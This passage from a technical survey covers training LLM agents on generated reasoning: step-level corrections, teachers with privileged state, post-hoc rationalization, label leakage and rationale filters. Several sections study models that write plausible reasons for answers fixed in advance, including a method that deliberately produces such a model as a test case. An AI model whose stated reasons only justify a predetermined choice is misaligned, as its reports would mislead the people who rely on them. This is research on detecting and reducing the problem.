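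The splice needs a sentence or two in which the agent notices its mistake. *STeCa* (2025), another method for correcting single steps, gives the writer of that passage the history up to the poor action, a statement that this action was not optimal, and the correct next action. The writer then produces a thought in which the agent recognises the problem and moves towards the correct action.

A splice can also misrepresent the environment. Suppose an agent in ALFWorld should take a cloth from the countertop but walks to a cabinet instead. If the data continue with the expert's "take cloth", the command appears to succeed in a place where it would fail. Executing the correction after the mistake avoids this, because the agent has to walk back to the countertop first.

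#### Corrections during the run

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, execute each correction as it is made. Their method, STeP, first trains Llama-2-7B-Chat on half of the expert trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. This agent then attempts the other half of the tasks while a teacher model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, checks every step.

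The teacher reads the task, the history, the agent's latest thought and action, and the environment's response. The team doesn't list the expert's action among these inputs. If the teacher judges the step wrong, it writes a first-person thought that describes and explains the error, then a corrective action. The environment executes that action, and the agent continues from there.

In one WebShop run, the customer wants a beige bath brush with a long handle for under $40. The agent finds a suitable product but selects green. In its next thought, the agent notes that this doesn't match the request. It then selects beige, buys the brush and receives the full reward.

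Chen, Xu and colleagues kept runs that contained at least one correction and fully succeeded, but dropped those with many errors. That left 708 runs from about 2,800 tasks. They combined these runs with the first half of the expert data. They then retrained the original Llama model on the combined data, instead of continuing from the agent they already had, to reduce the loss of its earlier abilities.

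#### Masking the wrong step

Plain imitation on the bath brush run would train the model to select green when the customer asked for beige. The loss can't tell that this step is in the data only as an example of what went wrong. STeP therefore removes it from the loss:

L = − Σ δᵢ log π_θ(tᵢ, aᵢ | history before step i)

Here tᵢ is the thought and aᵢ the action at step i. The mask δᵢ is 0 for steps the teacher marked as wrong and 1 for all others. In the bath brush run, the loss is computed on the search, the click on the product, the correction and the purchase, but not on the green selection.

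The green selection stays in the history that the model reads, because otherwise there would be nothing to correct. The model learns how to respond after selecting green, without learning to select it. Without the mask, it would be trained to make the mistake as often as to correct it. It might then learn a routine of picking the wrong colour, criticising itself and picking the right one.

Lauffer and colleagues' experiment with coding agents supports this reasoning, although their data contained no written reflections. Their agent improved far more when the loss excluded the student's turns.

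Masking prevents the model from imitating the mistake, but doesn't make the mistake less likely. A preference loss would lower the probability of selecting green.

The mask is also only as accurate as the teacher's judgement. If the teacher misses an error, training treats the wrong action as correct. If the teacher objects to a good step, the data shows an agent abandoning a sound action. Keeping only runs that finish the task removes some of these cases, but an agent can reverse a good step and still succeed.

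Chen, Xu and colleagues report that STeP improved results across the three environments compared with training on all the expert trajectories. STeP used about 3,500 trajectories, compared with about 5,600 for the baseline, but needed extra supervision from a model with 110 billion parameters. Because the teacher steps in as soon as it detects an error, the data probably contain few examples of an agent that has been off track for many steps.

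### The same methods in another team's experiments

The results for Early Experience and STeP come from the teams that designed them. Liu and colleagues provide an outside comparison of three of these methods, though not a neutral one, since they were proposing a rival method that came out ahead of all three. They implemented Early Experience's self-reflection, SAND and Agent-R, and trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on the same expert trajectories for each method:

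| Model and training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Early Experience | 86.4 | 79.1 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SAND | 85.7 | 83.1 | 20.3 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Agent-R | 87.9 | 81.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, imitation | 62.6 | 57.0 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Early Experience | 42.6 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
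| Olmo-3-7B, SAND | 36.9 | 28.1 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Agent-R | 66.4 | 63.9 | 13.4 | 9.3 |

On Qwen3-8B, Early Experience scored within 1 point of imitation in three of the four settings and 2.9 points higher on WebShop. On Olmo, it scored 42.62 on familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 62.62 for imitation, and the gap was about as large on new tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, self-reflection had never scored below imitation.

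The other methods also had mixed results. SAND raised Qwen's ScienceWorld score by more than 7 points but lowered its WebShop score by nearly 8. Agent-R improved ALFWorld results for both models but lowered Qwen's scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld. This version of Agent-R cuts a run at the first departure from the expert's path, while the original cuts at the first error the model can detect. A departure may not be an error. The description of the baseline also doesn't mention masking the wrong steps.

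Liu and colleagues also tested whether training Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld affected its general reasoning. Imitation lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 51.5 to 44.6 percent. The three methods that add written reasoning produced scores between 51.9 and 52.9 percent. This suggests that training on actions alone can weaken a model's reasoning, and that including reasons in the training text helps to preserve it. Including reasons doesn't always prevent a decline, however, and SAND lowered the score on a set of mathematics problems from 86.9 to 81.0 percent.

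#### Possible causes of the drop on Olmo

Liu and colleagues argue that these methods train a model to reproduce a fixed explanation instead of making its own judgement. That could explain why the gains on Qwen were small. It can't by itself explain the Olmo results, because Agent-R also imitates fixed text and still outperformed imitation learning in ALFWorld.

Early Experience and SAND, the two methods that lowered Olmo's ALFWorld scores, put reasoning before individual expert actions throughout a run. Agent-R adds a reflection where it changes course and then returns to the expert's actions. The frequent reasoning may therefore have lowered Olmo's scores. If Olmo wrote its own reasons, as the original method prescribes, many may have been wrong or irrelevant, because before training it completed at most 12 percent of the familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 50 percent for Qwen3-8B.

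Weakness before training isn't enough to explain the result, however. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B scored only 8.6 percent on ALFWorld before training, yet self-reflection raised its score after training from 78.1 to 85.9 percent. Training Olmo on reasons written by Qwen would test whether the quality of the writing was the cause.

The amount of training also differed. For ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues made two passes over 21,031 expert actions in batches of 16, which is about 2,600 updates, not counting the added reasons. Liu and colleagues' settings imply three passes over 10,240 actions in batches of 64, which is 480 updates, at a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' learning rate. A long reason takes more training to learn than a short command, so a model trained too briefly may write confused reasons and then act on them. Olmo's low imitation score is consistent with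 too little training, but it could also reflect a weaker model.

Liu and colleagues apparently used one alternative action per state for Early Experience, while Zhang and colleagues used up to three on ALFWorld and found that about two to four worked best. Using only one may have made the comparisons less informative, but it seems unlikely to turn a gain into a 20-point loss. Model size doesn't explain the loss either. On Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than Olmo, Liu and colleagues' version of Early Experience scored 88.6 percent on familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.0 for imitation, and 88.1 percent on new ones, compared with 83.6.

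Chance in training could still explain the drop. Olmo's scores on familiar ALFWorld tasks varied by only 3 to 4 points between runs, far less than the drop, but Liu and colleagues describe these runs as three repetitions of each evaluation. If all three tested the same trained model, they don't show how much retraining Olmo would change the score.

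## Reasons written after the answer is known

In self-reflection, STaR's hinted rationales and the thoughts added to AGENTBANK's trajectories, the model that writes the reason already has the correct action. The agent trained on this text has to write its reason before it chooses an action. Text made this way may only justify an answer that was fixed in advance, a risk that *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) calls post-hoc rationalization.

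### What the writer knows and the agent doesn't

Let s be the state, a⁺ the expert action and c the written reason. The writer draws the reason from a distribution q(c | s, a⁺), which depends on the answer. The agent has to draw it from p_θ(c | s), which doesn't. Training pushes the agent's distribution toward the writer's, and the closest match it can reach is an average over the possible answers:

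p(c | s) = Σ_a P(a⁺ = a | s) · q(c | s, a)

The agent learns to write the reason for an action about as often as the expert takes that action in states that look the same.

In the shirt example, the agent can see the budget and both prices, so an agent that works out the right action can also give the writer's reason for it. When the right action depends on something the agent can't see, several actions could be right, each for a different reason. The agent then picks one of these reasons more or less at random and states it as confidently as the writer, who knew the answer.

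For questions, Zelikman and colleagues describe the difference as p(r | x) versus p(r | x, y), where r is the rationale, x the question and y the answer. They suggest treating rationales written with the answer as a hint as an off-policy estimate of the reinforcement learning objective, meaning one made from samples of a different distribution. The standard estimate weights each sample by p(r | x) / p(r | x, y). If the model would write a rationale one time in a thousand without the hint and one time in two with it, the weight would be 0.002. STaR omits this correction and gives that rationale the same weight as any other in training.

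Even when the state contains enough information to determine the correct action, a reason written afterward can leave out the steps needed to find it. For example, an agent that writes "The blue shirt fits the budget, so I'll click it" must have compared the prices before writing "blue". Listing both prices first would let the agent compare them in writing, but a writer who already knows the answer doesn't need to list them.

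### Four faults

A reason written for a known answer can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different remedies:

- **It restates the label.** The agent clicks the blue shirt because "the blue shirt is the best choice here".
- **It uses privileged information**, meaning facts available to the writer but not to the agent when it acts. The agent walks to a closed cabinet because "the mug is in cabinet 3".
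- **It invents a fact to fit the answer.** The agent rejects the red shirt because "it has poor reviews", but the page shows no reviews.
- **It is true but played no part in the choice.** The agent notes that the blue shirt costs less than $20, but it always clicks the first result and would have clicked this one at $25.

Zelikman and colleagues found restatements among STaR's rationales even when the final answer was right. A typical one contains a claim that the answer must have some property, a claim that the chosen option has it, and the conclusion that the option is correct, but no explanation of why the option has the property.

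A reader can spot a restatement from the text alone, and an invented review by comparing the text with the page. Privileged information is harder to catch because it is true. "The mug is in cabinet 3" would pass a check against the simulator's record of the room, so a checker has to compare it with what the agent had seen by that step.

A reason can look perfect even if it played no part in the choice. To detect this, an experimenter has to change something, such as raising the blue shirt's price to $25, and see whether the agent still clicks the shirt. In one sense, no post-hoc rationale played a part in the choice, because its writer didn't choose the action. For training, the important question is whether the trained agent's own choices depend on the reasons it writes.

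### An object in one of 20 cabinets

Suppose an agent has to find a mug that is equally likely to be in any of 20 closed cabinets, and nothing in view gives a clue. The writer can read the simulator's list of objects. In one training room it writes "The mug is in cabinet 3", and the expert goes to cabinet 3, opens it and takes the mug. In the next room the mug is in cabinet 14, and the text and the actions change to match.

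An agent trained on thousands of such rooms can learn that a sentence of the form "The mug is in cabinet __" comes next and that every number is equally likely, but it can't learn where the mug is. The cabinet number therefore adds at least log 20, about 3.0, to the loss on each example. The loss can fall below that only if the model memorizes the training rooms, which doesn't help in a new room.

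The agent also learns to go to whichever cabinet it has just named, because the cabinet named and the cabinet opened always match in the training data. In a new room, it therefore writes "The mug is in cabinet 7" with no basis, acts on that stated reason, and is wrong 19 times out of 20.

Nothing in the data shows what to do next, because the expert never opened an empty cabinet. Suppose the agent has time to open 15 cabinets. Its chance of finding the mug depends on what it does after a failure:

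| After an empty cabinet, the agent | Chance of finding the mug |
|---|---|
| opens one it hasn't tried | 75% |
| names any of the 20 at random again | 54% |
| keeps returning to the same one | 5% |

The agent should learn to search. A suitable reason would be, "The mug isn't in view and could be in any cabinet, so I'll open the nearest one I haven't checked." The agent can write this sentence in any room from what it has seen.

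The expert's action also depends on the hidden location, so rewriting the reason isn't enough. If the writer deletes "The mug is in cabinet 3" but the expert still walks straight there in the data, the agent still learns to guess. The demonstration has to include a search that opens some empty cabinets.

The list of objects can still be useful if the locations follow a pattern. Suppose 60 percent of mugs are in the four cabinets above the counter and the rest are spread evenly over the other 16. An agent that searches those four first opens 6.5 cabinets on average, compared with 10.5 for a search in arbitrary order. Training on many rooms could teach this habit if the reasons describe where mugs tend to be, rather than presenting the location as knowledge of one room.

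### A teacher with access to hidden information

Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, tested how much of the hidden information a teacher should reveal. Their method, LEAP, builds on DAgger, which needs an expert who can correct the agent in whatever state it reaches. A language model often does this poorly, so LEAP gives the teacher model a privileged state, which contains information hidden from the agent. In ALFWorld, this state lists the objects the task needs, their locations and an efficient sequence of actions. In WebShop, it includes the required attributes and a product that would satisfy the request.

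Training works as follows:

1. The student, Llama-3-8B, first imitates demonstrations, with reasons added by GPT-4o.
2. The student attempts the training tasks without the privileged state.
3. GPT-4o reads each failed run together with the privileged state, and writes an improved reason and action for the student's steps.
4. The team adds the corrections to the earlier data, trains the student again and repeats the process.

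The teacher's prompt requires it to base each reason only on what the student had observed by that step, and to offer a general principle instead of revealing anything from the privileged state. In one example, the student was opening drawers one by one to find two cellphones, and the privileged state showed that one of them was on a desk. The teacher wrote that phones are often found in places like desks, and sent the student to the desk.

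On 134 new ALFWorld tasks, the student's success rate rose from 65.7 percent after imitation to 91.0 percent after one round of corrections. It fell to 83.6 percent after the second round and reached 91.8 percent after the third. Without privileged information, GPT-4o completed 65.7 percent of the same tasks and took nearly twice as many actions as the final student. On WebShop, the student's score rose from 29.4 to 61.8 in two rounds, while GPT-4o scored 58.4.

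#### How much to reveal

Choudhury and Sodhi then wrote five versions of the teacher's prompt, ranging from no use of the privileged state to full disclosure, and ran one round of training with each. The student completed 73.1 percent of tasks after training with no use of the privileged state, 91.0 percent with the standard prompt, and 5.2 percent (7 of 134) with full disclosure. It had completed 65.7 percent before the corrections, so training on the full-disclosure statements removed most of its ability, even though the statements were true.

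The published corrections for one task show the difference. The student has to put two kettles in a cabinet, and the kettles are on stove burners 3 and 4. The teacher without privileged information sends the student to a cabinet, a sensible guess that is wrong here. The teacher that discloses everything writes that burner 4 contains the kettle. The standard teacher writes that kettles are likely to be on burners or countertops. The last two teachers both recommend going to burner 4, so only their reasons differ in this example. One example can't show that the actions matched throughout the data, but the result is what we would expect from this one.

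Their analysis gives a name to the problem, the realizability gap. It measures how far the teacher's action probabilities are from those of the best student that sees only the history. They add up the absolute differences over all actions, which gives a number between 0 and 2. In the cabinet case, the teacher puts probability 1 on cabinet 3 and the student can do no better than 0.05 on each cabinet. The gap at that step is 0.95 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.9, close to the maximum. They prove that LEAP finds a student whose average performance per step is at least

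J(teacher) − H · (ε + γ)

Here J(teacher) is the teacher's average performance, ε is the average realizability gap, and H is the most that one wrong action can lower performance. γ shrinks as training goes on. More privileged information raises the teacher's performance but widens the realizability gap.

The analysis also suggests how to choose among possible corrections. The teacher could score each one by

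log π(correction | with privileged state) + λ log π(correction | without it)

where λ sets how heavily to penalize a correction that would be unlikely without the hidden facts. Suppose the informed teacher would write "The kettle is on burner 4" with probability 0.8 and "Kettles are often on the stove" with probability 0.2. Without the privileged state, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.1. With λ at 1, the products are 0.0008 and 0.02, so the general reason gets 96 percent of the weight. This resembles the correction that STaR leaves out, since both reduce the weight of text that the writer would hardly produce without help. Choudhury and Sodhi couldn't read GPT-4o's probabilities, so they relied on the instructions in the prompt.

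The instructions' ban on privileged information can produce invented facts when no general principle points to the right place. Among 20 identical cabinets, nothing favours cabinet 3 over cabinet 4. A teacher that must recommend cabinet 3 without revealing why may write that mugs are usually kept near the sink, whether or not cabinet 3 is near it. The better correction is to open the next unchecked cabinet, even though the teacher's privileged information shows that it is empty.

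#### Demonstrations by an informed teacher

Imitating a teacher that knew the hidden facts worked poorly even when its text didn't reveal them. Choudhury and Sodhi had a teacher with the privileged state complete the tasks itself, under the same ban on revealing it, and trained a student on the results. That student completed 42.5 percent of the new tasks, compared with 65.7 percent after ordinary imitation, though its successful runs were shorter, averaging 8.4 actions rather than 12.7. Choudhury and Sodhi explain that the student had seen only successful runs and couldn't recover from a wrong guess. It invented objects or kept visiting the same place.

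The teacher can be the agent's own model rather than a stronger one. When Llama-3-8B corrected its own runs using the privileged state, its ALFWorld success rose from 65.7 to 82.1 and then 91.8 percent, matching the best result with GPT-4o as teacher. On WebShop, self-correction raised the score only from 29.4 to 39.8. The privileged state in ALFWorld includes the object's location, which nearly solves the task. In WebShop it lists the required attributes, and the teacher must still work out which page to visit and when to buy.

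Each correction also forms a pair with the student's original step, so the team tried DPO on the same data. After one round, DPO reached 71.6 percent on new tasks, while imitating the corrections reached 91.0 percent. But the learning rate was 60 times lower for DPO, so the comparison doesn't settle which loss makes better use of corrections.

### Reasons that ignore the results

Early Experience includes a test of reasons that have no support from observed results. Zhang and colleagues had reasons written for the expert actions in the style of STaR, without showing the writer any alternative actions or what they led to. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the state, the reason and the action. The table also includes their attempt to make the imitation-trained agent reason at length during the test, although its training data contained no reasons:

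| Agent | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Imitation, with long reasoning forced at the test | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| STaR-style reasons | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

STaR-style reasons nearly halved the success rate on WebShop and lowered it by 6.3 points on ALFWorld, or eight games if the test set had 128. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to the reasons' lack of grounding, which may have introduced hallucinated facts. That is plausible, but they don't report how many reasons contained false statements.

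It is tempting to read the table as a comparison between post-hoc and honest reasoning. But self-reflection is post-hoc too, because its writer also knows the expert action. Knowing the answer therefore can't explain the 33-point difference between the two methods on WebShop. The methods differ in at least two other ways:

- The writer of a self-reflection sees the competing actions and their results.
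- Self-reflection's training data also include the original demonstrations.

If the team also followed STaR in discarding reasons that didn't lead to the expert's action, the agent had fewer examples to learn from.

The comparison with imitation is cleaner, but an agent trained on reasons also writes them during the test, which gives it more chances to go wrong before it acts. Performance collapsed when an agent trained on sound demonstrations was forced to reason, which shows how much damage unsuitable text can do.

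The loss may have been larger on WebShop because its demonstrations are weaker. A writer who must justify a poor click usually has to invent a reason, as with the headphones that "may not be the desired style". ALFWorld's demonstrations are optimal, so there is more often a true reason to give.

Two further versions would distinguish between the explanations. One would give the model writing the reasons the expert action and the alternatives, but not the results. If this version did as badly as the STaR-style baseline, the benefit would come from the results. The other would give the model the results of all the actions without identifying the expert's. If this version matched self-reflection, identifying the expert action would be unnecessary.

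### How often explanations give away the answer

A related problem arose in explanations collected from people before LLM agents existed. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) use "label leakage" for signals about the correct label that go beyond the meaning of the words in a rationale. Their example is E-SNLI, a dataset where people highlighted the words that show whether one sentence follows from another. The highlighting instructions differed by label, so the pattern of highlights could reveal the label by itself. A model trained and tested on the highlighted words reached nearly 100 percent accuracy, and Carton, Kanoria and Tan think this is probably due to leakage.

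*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) directly measured how often explanations in full sentences leak the correct answer. It studied ECQA and CoS-E, two sets of crowdsourced explanations for CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge that STaR also used. Three raters judged each explanation for a sample of 120 questions. By majority vote, 89 percent of ECQA's explanations and 52 percent of CoS-E's leaked the answer. An earlier round on the same questions gave 83 and 43 percent, with fairly low agreement between the raters.

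In a second test, people guessed the answer from the options and the explanation, without seeing the question. They were right for 78 percent of ECQA's explanations and 43 percent of CoS-E's, and they agreed with one another much more often when using ECQA's.

These rates don't mean that most of the explanations are bad, since an explanation naturally leads to the answer, as Sun and colleagues point out. One CoS-E question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The explanation, that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers, gives away the answer but also adds a relevant fact. Another question asks where to find a cheap book, and its explanation, "discount shop retail shop", only gives away the answer. Almost any useful reason for an action would also count as a leak by this measure, because it points to the action.

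Sun and colleagues therefore sorted 1,221 of CoS-E's explanations by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added knowledge. They trained T5, a small language model, to answer questions, with explanations attached to either none or 5 percent of the training questions. In both cases the model received the human explanation at test time:

| Explanation at the test | Questions | Trained without explanations | Trained with 5% |
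|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, no leak | 59 | 40.7% | 59.9% |
| Adds knowledge and leaks | 82 | 46.3% | 87.4% |
| Neither | 533 | 46.0% | 54.7% |
| Leaks only | 547 | 46.8% | 89.0% |

Explanations that only leaked the answer helped about as much as those that also added knowledge, so the model was probably just copying the answer from the explanation. But explanations that added knowledge without leaking the answer still raised accuracy by 19 points, though the size of this gain is uncertain because that group had only 59 questions.

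A model that relies on such help does badly without it. A model trained with an ECQA explanation for every question reached 97.8 percent accuracy with explanations at test time and 31.4 percent without them. A model trained on the questions alone scored 57.0 percent. The model trained with explanations relied partly on their order, since ECQA's explanations always discuss the correct option first. Shuffling their sentences at test time lowered its accuracy from 97.8 to 76.3 percent.

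One of the experiments comes close to the situation of an agent, which has to write its own explanation. Sun and colleagues trained T5 to write explanations from the question and options alone, without the answer. The training targets were the human explanations, written by people who knew the answers. They then trained other T5 models to answer the questions using the generated explanations. Accuracy was between 44 and 46 percent when the training and test explanations came from the same generator, well below the 57.0 percent without any explanations.

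T5 is very small by current standards, and the generator may have lacked the knowledge to write good explanations. It had also been trained on the human explanations for the training questions, so its own explanations were probably more accurate on those questions than on the test questions. The answering models would then have learned to rely too much on its explanations.

### Reasons that follow the choice

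Even when the prompt doesn't include the answer, a model may choose one before it reasons. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions directly, and used the resulting probabilities as a measure of what each model already believed. They then had the models write out their reasoning before answering. In the main analysis, of Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, when the model's initial beliefs were strong, it tended to write shorter reasoning, with more explanation of the favoured answer and less of why it rejected the alternatives. This reasoning was also more likely to support its initial answer.

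Written reasoning helped little where such beliefs dominated. Mistral-7B scored 71.1 percent on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly and 69.0 percent when it reasoned first. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning first raised its score from 21.7 to 34.3 percent. The evidence is a correlation, and an easy question could produce both a confident answer and a short explanation. But the models also tended to keep confident answers that were wrong, which the easiness of the questions doesn't explain. Larger models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

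The pattern is a concern for agents because an agent trained to imitate thousands of demonstrations may be nearly certain of its next click before it writes anything. Reasons added to its training text could then only explain a choice already made, even if each reason is true.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to deliberately produce a model that justifies an answer it already has, for use as a test case. The experimenters put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for plausible reasoning, and used the model's ordinary reasoning as the target text. Only the prompt changed, so the same text the model had written to derive an answer became a justification for an answer it had been given.

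STaR instead removes the hint before training, so the trained model can't copy the answer from the prompt. If the written steps contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer, the model may learn to use them because they are the easiest way to get there.

### What post-hoc reasons can still teach

Several results show that training on reasons written for a known answer can improve a model. In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, adding such reasons raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, but the added reasons covered just 0.5 percent of the training problems. The model that used them also trained for ten more rounds.

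Hints helped most clearly with addition. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one round with hints, and it could learn sums of several lengths at once. Without hints, it had to become good at short sums before it made progress on longer ones. Addition suits the method because the question contains everything needed to find the answer, and each written step either follows from the last or doesn't. Knowing the total helps the writer produce a correct calculation, which the model can later carry out without knowing the total.

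The thoughts that GPT-3.5 added to AGENTBANK's finished trajectories helped agents on new kinds of task but made little difference on familiar ones. GPT-3.5 wrote them without seeing the results of competing actions, much like the model that wrote the reasons in the STaR-style baseline that did so badly on WebShop. The two experiments used different models, tasks and annotators, so the difference in their results can't be traced to a single cause. Still, the AGENTBANK result is evidence against the view that ungrounded reasons always do harm.

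LEAP's first stage also depends on post-hoc reasons. GPT-4o saw the expert's observations and actions, and had to justify each action using only what the expert had observed by then. Choudhury and Sodhi didn't train a version without these reasons, so the benefit of the reasons is unknown. But the restriction to what the expert had already observed is easy to add, and it directly addresses the problem of explaining earlier steps with later events.

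*Post-Reasoning* (2026) removes the mismatch by changing the order of the text. The model gives its answer first and then justifies it. In training, the loss covers only the justification:

L = − Σₜ log p_θ(cₜ | x, y, earlier tokens of c)

The model now writes the reason as the original writer did, after seeing both the question x and the answer y. The paper claims that this improves models that answer without reasoning first, with almost no extra overhead. The justification can't affect an answer written before it, so any benefit must come from changes to the shared weights or from the instruction to justify the answer afterwards. An agent would click the blue shirt and then explain the budget. It would avoid acting on an invented reason, but it would also lose the chance to compare prices in writing before clicking.

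Post-hoc reasons are most promising when the state contains the grounds for the action and the reasons spell them out. They are hardest to trust when there are few options. Zelikman and colleagues warn that STaR produces many poor rationales when a guess is likely to be right, as with yes-or-no questions. A choice between two actions has the same problem, because a model that writes nonsense and then guesses will pick the expert action half the time.

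## Testing and filtering generated reasons

A common safeguard is to keep a reason only if it ends in the right answer. This does little when the model writing the reason has already seen the answer, because almost every reason then passes. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of reasoning that both pass this check. One model wrote both sets for the same problems, one with the answer in the prompt and an instruction to argue toward it, and the other with neither. The sets were the same size and their texts were equally long, but training on the set written with the answer gave much worse results. By varying the prompt, the paper traces the damage to the instruction rather than to seeing the answer. The typical symptom was an answer stated near the start of the text, which is easy to search for.

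### What simple filters miss

The simplest filter looks for phrases that reveal the writer was given the answer. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, collected 252,507 rationales for Chinese language tasks from a commercial model that had the correct label in its prompt. They dropped any rationale whose final answer differed from the label, then searched the rest for phrases such as "supports the given label". Annotators deleted those sentences or rewrote the argument, which was necessary for about 50 rationales in 10,000. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse cyber threats, instead prompts the writer not to use phrases like "given the answer".

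A model can work backward from a label to a rationale that doesn't mention the label. In one test, Shi, Bian and colleagues gave a model the questions "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" with the wrong label, "unmatched". The model wrote that both questions seem to ask for the same thing, but that some contexts might call for a more precise expression, and concluded that the questions don't match. This rationale contains no forbidden phrase and ends in the given label, so it would pass both filters. Banning the phrases in the prompt may make checking harder, because it removes the most visible sign that the model worked backward.

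#### Does the action follow from the reason?

Another filter uses a language model to judge whether the reason is sufficient for the action. *Embodied CoT Distillation From LLM To Off-the-shelf Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this filter in DEDER, a method for training small models to plan household tasks. For each expert action, a large model answers seven questions about the situation, including what the goal is, which objects matter and what to do next. The same model then judges whether the action can be derived from these answers alone. If it can't, the process repeats with different worked examples in the prompt.

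This check catches reasons that leave something out, but a reason that only restates the expert's action passes easily. In the example that Choi and colleagues print, the agent is holding an apple that belongs in a pan, and the expert's next action is to go to the stove burner. The seventh answer is that the most efficient behaviour now is to move to the stove burner. The action can be derived from that answer alone, so the check would succeed even if the other six were useless.

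A stricter version would remove any sentence that names the next action before asking. The apple example would probably still pass, because two of the other answers place the pan on the stove burner and list moving to the pan as a remaining step. "The blue shirt is the best choice here" would be removed entirely.

#### Are the claims true, and could the agent know them?

When the experimenter has executed the actions, as in self-reflection, a checker can compare each claim in a reason with the pages or rooms the actions led to. This exposes invented facts, such as the red shirt's poor reviews.

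A generated reason can be true but rely on privileged information the agent doesn't have, such as "The mug is in cabinet 3". Checking whether each claim is true doesn't catch this, so the checker must also compare each claim with the state available to the agent. Neither check catches a reason that only restates the label, because it contains no fact to check.

#### Does the choice depend on the reason?

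In *PINTO* (Wang, Chan et al., 2022), a model with 20 billion parameters writes a reason for every option in a multiple-choice question without being given the correct answer. A smaller model then scores the options using these reasons.

The smaller model might still ignore the reasons and answer from the question alone. To discourage this, the team also trains it on examples where the reasons are hidden or some of their words are replaced at random. In those examples the training target is less certain:

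target = (1 − ε) × correct answer + ε × equal probability for every option

With five options and ε at 0.5, the correct option's target falls from 1 to 0.6, and each other option's target rises from 0 to 0.1. A model that ignores the reasons would be equally confident with and without them, so it can't match both sets of targets.

For the two shirts, this would mean writing one reason for each click without indicating which click was the expert's. The method relies on accurate support being harder to find for a wrong option than for a correct one. That may hold for factual questions, but the lily example shows that a model can argue fluently for a wrong answer when asked to.

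### Discounting leaked words with RORA

The value of a reason can also be measured by how much it helps a second model predict the answer. A reason that simply gives the answer away gets a high score by this measure. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to measure the help that remains when the second model disregards such giveaways. For a question x with answer y and rationale r, the score is the average of

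log p₁(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)

Here p₀ comes from a model trained on the question alone, and p₁ from a model trained to use the rationale but not its leaking words. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Find the leaking words.** A very small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The team measures how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset and flags the most influential ones. The model is small on purpose, since it can't follow an argument and has to rely on giveaways.
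2. **Rewrite them.** Another model rewrites the flagged passages to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" now also appears as "The answer is False", while the recorded answer stays the same.
3. **Train the evaluator.** The evaluator learns from all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it toward a rule that works equally well on each. The rewritten words no longer predict the answer, so it has to use the rest of the text.

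Deleting the flagged words would be simpler, but the gaps can also reveal the answer. In "Horses do ___ eat meat", the missing word is almost certainly "not".

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts:

| Rationale | RORA | Without the leak correction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
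| Question and answer combined in a sentence | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 |

Without the correction, the answer alone scores more than five times as high as the facts. The answer's score of 0.673 is close to log 2 (about 0.693), the maximum information available about a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers. With the correction, adding the answer to the facts hardly changes the score.

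ECQA's crowdsourced explanations leaked the answer more often than CoS-E's, but they score higher on RORA (1.30 versus 0.398). ECQA's explanations apparently contain much more useful information besides the leaked answer.

In the mug example, the small model should flag the cabinet number, and rewriting would pair "The mug is in cabinet 14" with the expert's trip to cabinet 3. The evaluator would learn to ignore the number, and the score would fall toward zero. This is a prediction, because the experiments covered question answering, not agents.

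The score is better suited to comparing sets of rationales than to filtering single ones. It ranked the rationales of four language models in the same order as human raters did, but its correlation with their ratings of individual rationales was only 0.36. It also doesn't test whether a rationale is true, so a rationale that supports the answer with an invented fact may score well.

### Keeping the reasons that help: LeAct

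Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, let the model in training judge which reasons are useful. Their experts are mostly programs that compute near-optimal strategies for card and dice games but give no explanations. The student is Qwen3-8B, which first trains on a small set of examples from stronger language models. Each round then has four steps:

1. **Explain.** The student reads the state and a summary of the expert's choice, and writes eight explanations of why that choice is best.
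2. **Score.** The student reads the state with one of these explanations, but without the summary, and predicts the action. The score is the rise in the expert action's log-probability compared with four attempts in which the student reasons unaided.
3. **Select.** The two explanations with the largest gains stay, provided that the gains are above zero.
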